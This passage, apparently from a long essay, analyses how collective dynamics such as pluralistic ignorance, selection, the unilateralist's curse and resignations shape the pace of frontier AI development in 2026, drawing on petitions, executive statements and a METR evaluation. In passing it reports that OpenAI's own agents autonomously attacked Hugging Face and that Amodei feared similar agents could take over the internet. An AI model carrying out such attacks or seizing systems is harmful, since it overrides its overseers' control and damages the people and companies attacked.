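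This uncertainty left room for the pressure that Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's framework, felt under the old pause pledge. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the higher capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a drastic slowdown, perhaps for years, and he thought the public would have gained little from the slowdown. The pressure also affected judgements about whether the safeguards were on track.

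Such pressure can change a result without anyone lying. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, but any one reasonable test has a 20% chance of missing it. If staff can choose among the results of five such tests with independent errors, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss the capability. Staff who hope the model is safe may look for flaws in the four worrying tests and accept the reassuring one.

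Karnofsky's account doesn't show that the pressure changed a decision, and he was defending his own revision. But people so closely involved rarely acknowledge that a company's own safety rule gave it a reason to misjudge its models.

His solution was to remove the automatic consequence, so that staff could report a danger without triggering a pause. This makes it easier to report honestly, but it also makes a report less likely to stop anything. Outside testers could ease the conflict if they had enough access. NASA had an external safety panel before both accidents, but Vaughan found that it inspected the agency too rarely. NASA's internal safety staff could not run independent tests, and problems reached them only if the engineers had already defined those problems as serious.

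## Mistaken beliefs about what other people want

A rule can collapse even though most people want to keep it, because each of them thinks the others don't. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most other members do not. A common example is a lecture that nobody can follow. When the lecturer asks for questions, each student sees the others sitting quietly, concludes that they understood, and stays quiet too.

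Suppose eight of ten AI companies privately favour slower development. Each would say so publicly if it believed that at least five of the other nine agreed, but each thinks only three do. All eight stay silent, and each takes the others' silence as evidence that it was right. But each actually has seven others that agree with it, so a trustworthy count of private opinions would be enough to make all eight speak at once. Unlike companies in Granovetter's threshold model, which react to what others have done, these companies react to what they think others want.

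Competition makes such mistakes likely, because a company that races reluctantly looks much like one that races eagerly. Suppose a company thinks its rival is as likely to be eager as reluctant. An eager rival would certainly work fast, but a reluctant one would also work fast 90% of the time for fear of falling behind. Seeing the rival work fast should therefore raise the probability that it is eager only from 50% to 53%. A company that treats a rival's speed as proof that it is eager will badly overestimate how many competitors want to race.

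People also mislead each other deliberately. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. This often causes pluralistic ignorance, but either can occur alone. Citizens of a dictatorship may all know that their neighbours hate the government and still cheer at its parades because they fear the police. The reluctant company, by contrast, misleads its rivals without saying anything false.

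In Kuran's account, people weigh the discomfort of hiding their views against the punishment for expressing them, which falls as more people speak out. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will, but nobody can see anyone else's. A small event can lower one person's threshold and start a cascade that surprises even the people who take part in it. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year before it happened, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Kuran reports that 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

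Both mechanisms therefore allow sudden reversals without any change in what people privately want. But a reversal also gives people new reasons to lie. After the old order falls, its sincere supporters may claim they always opposed it, so the number of people who speak up afterwards can be much larger than the number who had been hiding their views.

### An experiment in Riyadh

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested what happens when someone corrects such a mistake. Their experiment involved 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually made the final decision on whether their wives worked. The men came in groups of about 30, mostly from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurately guessing how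 many others in their group agreed, and nearly three-quarters guessed too low.

The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had been told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. About 9% of the first group and 7% of the second had such a job, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

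Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, the difference in sign-ups must come from the information. But AI companies have more to lose than these men did. A husband who defied the supposed norm risked some disapproval from his neighbours, and that disapproval turned out to be largely imaginary. Even if a company learned that its rivals also wanted to slow down, it would still lose customers if it did so and they didn't. Correcting its beliefs helps most in an assurance game, where it prefers to be careful as long as the others are.

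AI researchers have also overestimated their colleagues' faith in building bigger systems. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked specialists in language processing for their own views and their guesses about the views of others. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average guess was that 47% would. The survey predates ChatGPT and didn't cover slowing down AI development. Anonymously asking employees of frontier AI companies whether they favor slowing down, and how many of their colleagues they think do, would directly measure pluralistic ignorance about the pace of development.

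### Enforcing a rule that nobody likes

People sometimes hide their views and even punish others for expressing the same views. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy model this in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), named after Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes. Scolding people who doubt the clothes makes a person's own praise look sincere rather than like a lie told to fit in.

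The simulated population contains a few true believers in a norm and a large majority who mildly dislike it. A person who dislikes the norm complies if the share of neighbours enforcing it exceeds the strength of that person's conviction. If the share exceeds the conviction plus the burden of enforcing, the person enforces the norm too.

Suppose conviction and cost are both 0.2, and 5% of the population are true believers. If everyone can see everyone else, the pressure is only 5%, so none of the others comply. But if people see only their neighbours, someone with four true believers among eight neighbours faces 50% pressure, which is enough to make that person comply and enforce. That person's neighbours then face more pressure, and the norm can spread to people who have no true believers near them. Centola and colleagues found that a small cluster of believers could impose a norm on almost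 everyone. Adding a few links between distant people tended to prevent the spread, because people who saw more of the population could tell how weak the support was.

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports similar behaviour in the laboratory. People who had gone along with a group's wrong verdict on some wines rated an honest dissenter lower in public than in private.

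An engineer at an AI company who has private doubts might mock a colleague's worries as "doomerism" to look loyal. If the model applies, such mockery is most likely to spread among staff who hear only from their own team, and contact with people at other companies should weaken it.

False enthusiasm can also favour caution. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. When a few have done so, he writes, the other companies have almost always become much more interested in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz generally likes this, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care. A safety practice could then spread through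 the industry because companies think recruits want it, when hardly any do.

### Races that begin as beliefs

In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is about to fail. They withdraw their money to be safe, which ruins the bank. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Afterwards, the depositors can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right.

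Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh applied this idea to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talking about a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it would make countries feel insecure and discourage dialogue between them. If a race did begin, developers would have a reason to neglect safety. Winning might be dangerous too, because it would concentrate power. They recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good, although a change of language would do little to stop a rival who was already racing.

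The missile gap is the usual historical warning. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting about his factories. An American intelligence estimate from early 1960 predicted 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign that year. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still above the true number of about four.

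The United States built about 1,000 missiles anyway, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had overtaken it. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, in *Why Policy Makers Should Beware Claims of New "Arms Races"* (2022), use the case to argue that governments often see races that don't exist. It is less certain how far the American buildup caused the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to build missiles, including its humiliation in the Cuban crisis of 1962, and might have built them even if the Americans had stopped.

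Today's version concerns China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of an American pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He could have meant that Chinese developers are close behind, that their government wants to build superintelligence first, or that it would refuse a deal to slow down.

The best-supported claim is that Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Amodei wrote that American models are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead", in a passage of his second essay that StanislavKrym quotes. But Chinese companies would probably keep building quickly while American ones did, whether or not their government would prefer a mutual slowdown. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of what China would do if offered one. ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*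 (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, but a lack of evidence for such an effort doesn't show that China would agree to limits.

If American officials never propose a pause because they are sure China would refuse, they will never find out whether they were right. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, but he also wants to negotiate, which could test that assumption about China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he compared a limit on AI that improves itself to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. A limit on AI would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missiles but cannot show a training run's purpose or speed.

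### The July petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement with 1,224 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause, with a third party checking that every company complied. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the text was vague about the danger. He suspected that readers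 would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking into other companies' computers, while some signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wanted the option to slow down, but weak evidence of anything more.

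By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares don't measure support. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so they probably include people who don't work on building models, and some supporters may never have seen the petition or may have been afraid to sign. Some employees may have signed to please their employers. Amodei had signed the petition, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so employees there may have risked little by signing.

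The petition did change some people's beliefs about others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, became more optimistic about how the world would handle the technology, largely because of the petition. Mowshowitz took it as evidence that support for caution was stronger than he had thought. But both men are outside the companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he was glad to see a consensus across companies, though he may not have been surprised by it.

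### Nine hours in September

On Saturday, 12 September, at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that the four companies, which rarely agree on anything, set aside years of feuds.

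This looks like the sudden reversal that Kuran's theory permits, and Musk fits the theory best. He had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and Mowshowitz had remarked on his company's absence from the July petition. He may have been waiting until enough others had spoken. But he could also have changed his mind, or adopted a view once it had become respectable.

Hidden support is a poor explanation for the other three. Hassabis and Amodei had said at Davos in January that they would prefer a slower pace, and Altman's company had proposed an international body that could slow development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had also told staff he was open to a pause coordinated with rivals. The leaders almost certainly knew each other's stated views. They may still have doubted each other's sincerity,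 and three short endorsements of Amodei's essay would have done little to settle that.

An openly known dilemma fits this history better than mistaken beliefs do. Everyone may have known that the others would prefer to go slower, and that none would do so alone. The petition described competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". If so, the statements corrected no mistake and would change little without an enforceable agreement. Altman's comments complicate this view, because he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. However, addressing safety is a broader and easier promise than slowing down.

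Neither explanation accounts well for the timing, since companies had been in much the same dilemma for years. Amodei's own explanation is that he became more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He says he changed his mind over the preceding few months because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

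Other people's words and actions support this account. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training by 18 August, after the attack and before any of the September endorsements. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest at the race. A shared fright can make many people speak up within weeks of each other even if none had been hiding anything. But the three replies on 12 September were reactions to Amodei's essay, so fear better explains why people spoke up that month than why those replies came that day.

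The timing may also have been political. The statements came 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were urging their leaders to act on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Supporting a moderate slowdown might help companies avoid stricter measures. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their support for a slowdown was a bid to control their own regulation or "an election-season psyop". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

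Lobbying against audits is hard to reconcile with wanting everyone to be checked. But executives can be frightened and also see a political advantage in saying they are. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That would be an expensive gesture if he had otherwise been ready to sell, but outsiders can't know whether he was.

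Fear probably made the leaders more willing to slow down, and politics made September a good time to say so. The open dilemma explains why their proposals relied so heavily on rivals and governments. Hidden support may have mattered more among employees, whose views were less public than their bosses'. About one in 25 employees signed a petition, but that doesn't show how many had been silent or why.

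### What the companies did

Sacks proposed a reasonable test, because a company that only wants to look cautious has little reason to make a real sacrifice. OpenAI's August pause meets part of the test, since no law required the company to stop. But the pause followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents, so the company may have needed to stop for its own sake. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company said the pause was meant to ensure the technology's safety. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September and presented it as a "generational leap".

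In the September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could help correct mistaken beliefs about rivals, because an evaluator who works inside a company can see whether it is keeping its commitments. The White House agreement signed later that month advocated similar steps for the industry.

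The most awkward evidence for Anthropic came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which took the first such close look. METR studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own contribution was probably the main reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also judged that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

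By METR's estimate, Anthropic was speeding up sharply while its chief executive was becoming convinced that the industry had to slow down. A rival who judged the company by its pace would have seen a competitor trying to win. This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. Most of the year that METR compared with earlier periods came before his essay, and he gave faster progress as one of his reasons for writing it. The estimate may also apply only to well-defined tasks that a computer can grade.

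Anthropic's costliest known response was to delay training for six weeks. Amodei announced the delay in an essay on 30 November, after the election and less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay therefore can't have been meant to win votes in November or to attract buyers before the shares went on sale. It could still have had a political purpose, because the essay proposed legislation and the new Congress was likely to consider some. Anthropic moved staff to safety and related work from the teams that build and run its most advanced models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Moving them cost more than hiring extra safety staff would have.

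Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race, but it is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic progresses twice as fast as before and loses six weeks of every year, it still makes about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate each year. The true loss is probably smaller, because the delay affects only the first stage of training one model and other research can continue. Mowshowitz objects more generally that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and that this encourages others to join both races.

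OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A competitor could read that sentence as a promise of restraint or as a warning to hurry.

Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts if they were free to report what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution in a race, but rivals then have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

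## Who enters, who stays and who leaves

A group can become less cautious even if no individual does, because its membership changes. This is selection, a change in a collective outcome caused by who enters, survives or leaves. It can happen without rivals or mistaken beliefs.

Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 would object to a risky release. Twenty of them leave, and the company replaces them from a pool in which 10% would object. The team now has 12 objectors, 10 original and 2 new, although nobody has changed their mind. If the managers hold back any release that at least 20 people oppose, they would have held this one back before the departures but will now go ahead with it.

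| Change to a team of 100 with 30 objectors | Objectors afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20 objectors leave; 10% of newcomers would object | 12 of 100 |
| 20 objectors leave; 30% of newcomers would object | 16 of 100 |
| 20 people leave at random; 10% of newcomers would object | 26 of 100, on average |
| Nobody leaves; the team hires 200 people, of whom 10% would object | 50 of 300 |

Random turnover does little harm in this example. The number falls steeply only when the objectors leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to expect objectors to leave. The people who care most about quality, who would also have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave a declining organisation.

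Fast hiring cuts the objectors' share from 30% to 17% even if no one leaves. This may matter a lot at AI companies, which have grown quickly. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

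A yearly staff survey would show the same fall from 30% to 12% if people had grown used to the risk. Distinguishing this from a change in who works there requires asking the same people both times.

### Markets as filters

The economist Armen Alchian applied this reasoning to companies in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Companies can't know which choice will earn the most, so he asked what would happen if they chose blindly. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing why anyone took it. In the same way, the companies that survive in a market are those whose practices happen to make money, whatever their owners intended.

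In Alchian's account, a company survives if it makes some profit, which is easier than making the most possible. Where competition is weak, companies with quite different aims can survive. He also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits go to bold and lucky people instead of careful ones.

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued that economists' theory of the firm works better than their theory of the consumer because competition can drive out firms that fail to seek profit but does not remove consumers who choose badly. They concluded that an analyst can explain behaviour by constraints, without psychology, when the constraints are as tight as those on firms, but must consider what people want when the constraints are loose.

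If selection among AI developers is strong, it hardly matters whether Anthropic dropped its pause pledge to protect its revenue or to protect its influence over safety, because a company that kept a ruinous promise would soon be gone. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI and who now campaigns about its dangers, made a similar argument in a 2026 talk. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* quotes him as saying that companies led by people of goodwill must still do what the others do or "they're going to disappear."

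### What money selects for

Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer needs either large investors or a rich parent company. Investors therefore choose who gets to compete. A founder who planned to stop at the first sign of danger would struggle to raise billions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic claimed a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to go public.

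This filter favours people who expect AI to be enormously profitable and can persuade others of it, but it doesn't necessarily favour carelessness. Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and by Karpf's account it was also ahead commercially. Business customers may pay more for a model they can rely on.

Selection seems weaker once a developer is funded. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. All nine companies in the institute's index are still in business, including the three that got an F, so companies have been able to survive with very different levels of care.

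Selection is even weaker when there are few companies. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of surviving each funding round and a careless one has a 90% chance. Of 500 careful and 500 careless companies, about 164 careful and 295 careless ones would survive five rounds, and the careful share would drop from 50% to 36%. If an industry starts with only two of each, careless survivors outnumber careful ones just 53% of the time. The numbers are equal 33% of the time, and careful survivors outnumber careless ones 14% of the time. Luck, or one founder's stubbornness, may shape an industry this small as much as market rewards do.

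Bengio's remark also conflates selection with the fear of it. A company that lowers its safeguards to avoid going under is changing its behaviour in response to incentives, as in the race models. Investors could remove that fear by promising to fund the company through a long pause, but that would not help people who never raised the money to start.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody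 knows.

Suppose a certain kind of model is unsafe to release, and each developer that builds one has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the developers' errors are independent, five developers all judge correctly with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at least one releases the model in 41% of cases. With ten developers, the figure is 65%. The risk rises even though each developer's judgement is as good as before, because the most optimistic developer determines whether the model is released.

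Extra care by a single company helps little. To keep the overall chance of a wrong release at 10%, five developers would each have to cut their own error rate to about 2%, and ten developers to about 1%. If four companies are wrong 2% of the time and a fifth is wrong 40% of the time, at least one releases the unsafe model in 45% of cases. Even if the four careful companies never made a mistake, that would fall only to 40%.

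These figures hold only if the developers' errors are independent, which they may not be, as with the ten small risks. If developers always reach the same verdict, the chance of a wrong release is 10% however many there are. Suppose half of each developer's 10% comes from a faulty test that misleads everyone at once, and the other half from its own mistakes. Then at least one of five developers releases the model in 28% of cases, and at least one of ten in 45%. Errors also stop being independent when developers react to each other. After one developer releases a model, the rest may decide that releasing is fine. This doesn't change the chance of at least one release, but it multiplies the number of unsafe models in use.

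Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group in some way, for instance by acting only if most of the others would. If five developers with independent errors followed the majority, they would release the unsafe model less than 1% of the time. But a majority can also wrongly block something useful. The rule suits people who share a goal but disagree about the facts, whereas a company that stands to earn billions from a release has a reason to ignore the vote, and perhaps to misjudge the risk.

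The curse is worst when nobody can undo the act. A company can withdraw a model after a mistake if it runs the model only on its own computers, but not once people have downloaded it.

### If I do not, someone else will

People who work on dangerous technology often say that refusing would be pointless because somebody else would do the work. The strength of this argument depends on how completely that person would replace them.

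Suppose a researcher's work brings a dangerous model forward by ten days. If the researcher leaves and an equally good successor starts at once, replacement is complete and the departure doesn't delay the model. If the successor achieves 70% as much, replacement is partial and the model arrives three days later than if the researcher had stayed. If the job stays empty, it arrives ten days later.

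If someone whose work makes the model safer would be completely replaced, their leaving does no harm. So a person who says that quitting a dangerous job is useless, because anyone could do it, can't also say that safety staff must stay, unless safety staff are harder to replace, which they may well be. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel that they must either continue, and risk taking part in enormous harm, or stop and let "less conscientious people" take their place. Such newcomers are only partial replacements, even if they are equally skilled engineers. In the team of 100, each objector who leaves reduces the number of objectors by 0.9 on average.

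The answer also depends on how many people leave. A company can replace one researcher who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, but it could hardly replace half of its pretraining researchers in the same month. Each employee may therefore be right that their own departure would not slow anything, but an appeal to all of them might succeed if enough acted on it together.

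Companies use the same argument about themselves, and here timing matters. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group working on cyber defence could use them. By October, Anthropic said, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Someone else did eventually do it, but the defenders had a head start. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

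Leaving the race altogether differs from delaying a release. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the usual worry about leaving as a trap, in which stopping gives the frontier to "whoever is least worried about it". But having one fewer competitor can make the others more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster is 60% with five teams and 50% with four when no team knows its own or the others' capability, maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. The model assumes identical teams, but people dispute whether Anthropic is like the others.

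Replaceability also concerns only consequences. Someone may refuse to help build something they think could kill people, even if their refusal has no effect on whether it gets built.

### The resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed no one else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He urged researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. Fortune (2026) criticized him for giving no specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which makes his sincerity harder to question. Unvested equity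 also affects who leaves, because it gives people with doubts a reason to wait.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's working habits, a problem he thought went deeper than any rule. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on his departure, had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, he wrote that OpenAI improves its guardrails by looking for problems after release, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems do. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

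OpenAI has seen departures on this scale before. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI had left within months, and he described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about those dangers. OpenAI dissolved two safety teams that year after their leaders left, according to The Next Web. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, announced that he was leaving too. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* (Tom's Guide) reports that Chloé Bakalar, apparently the company's only dedicated ethicist, left after less than a year.

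All this fits the story of the 20 objectors but covers only half of it, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how worried their replacements are. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told employees that bringing safety work into model development would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions. If he is right, objectors could have more influence even if there are fewer of them.

The idea that worry drives people out fits Anthropic less well. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, stayed, and said he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If worried people tended to leave, one might expect senior employees to be less concerned. But senior people often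 joined early, when few people were interested unless they were worried, so Marks's remark would also be true if each year's recruits had been less worried than the last.

Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether staying helps. A company could therefore lose everyone who thinks staying is futile and keep hundreds of frightened people who think staying is their duty. Whether those people restrain anything depends on whether they speak up. Coxon told *Time* that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

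Resignations can also move cautious employees to other organizations. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman moved there in 2024. These departures may have made OpenAI's staff less cautious without changing the industry's average. Benton left Anthropic for the outside evaluator METR. None of these moves took a safety researcher out of the field, as a change of career would have.

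### Bengio's appeal and Amodei's defence

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked employees to leave. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each company's and each country's claim that it must win the race because only it can be trusted. He also admitted to years of "motivated reasoning" about his own research, a mistake that people could also make when they conclude that the job they love is the one that helps most.

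Bengio offered an alternative employer in LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Critics doubt that such a project can catch up with the frontier in time to matter. Bengio was also recruiting for his own organisation, though he stood to gain much less from that than Amodei does from Anthropic's success.

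Amodei's defence, which he calls the "race to the top", is that a careful company at the frontier raises everyone's standards. In his November essay, he gives three ways this happens. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques such a company publishes, its good practices attract talented people whom rivals also want, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He claims that this makes the total risk lower than it would be without Anthropic. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

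In October, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, he had listed nine decisions that he said cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included the Mythos delay and strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. The list is good evidence that Anthropic has given up money, but weaker evidence about everyone else's standards, which the theory is about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, grants that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

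Amodei and Bengio would have to measure how a careful company affects its rivals' safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose the company has a one-in-five chance of winning a race and a 90% chance that its AI is safe if it wins, while its four rivals' AI would be safe only 40% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is 50%. If the company quits and its rivals, under less pressure, make their AI safe 50% of the time, the chance of disaster is still 50%, so its presence makes no difference. Amodei is right if the company stays and its example raises the rivals to 50%, because the chance of disaster then falls to 42%. Bengio is right if its speed instead pushes them down to 30%, which raises the chance of disaster to 58%.

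The record so far partly supports each side. Rivals copied the idea of a safety framework within months, which supports Amodei, but the leading companies later weakened the most burdensome promises in those frameworks. Anthropic has promised to match a rival's better safeguards, which shows that it is willing to follow a good example, but nobody has shown that a rival took a comparably burdensome step because of Anthropic.

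Anthropic's six-week training delay is a fair test of the race to the top, because a rival would lose time by matching it. If another leading developer delays its own training without an accident forcing it to, and its staff or internal records show that Anthropic's example was a reason, that would be the best evidence yet for the race to the top. If rivals use the six weeks to catch up, that would count against it. Evidence that they brought releases forward whenever Anthropic took the lead would count against it more, but outsiders can't tell this from release dates alone, because a company may have planned an early launch anyway.

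Employees deciding whether to leave would find it useful to know how often internal objections delayed or changed a release, and whether that happened less after the objectors left. The records of this are less public, but companies hold them, and evaluators with the same access as employees could read them. If objections had almost never changed anything, even when many employees objected, Bengio's appeal would be hard to answer.

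## How user feedback shapes what AI systems do

Users mostly influence an AI product without meaning to, by rating its answers and coming back the next day. The developer combines millions of these choices into one model that everybody uses. The model's behaviour therefore depends on both what users choose and how the developer counts their choices.

### From a click to a model

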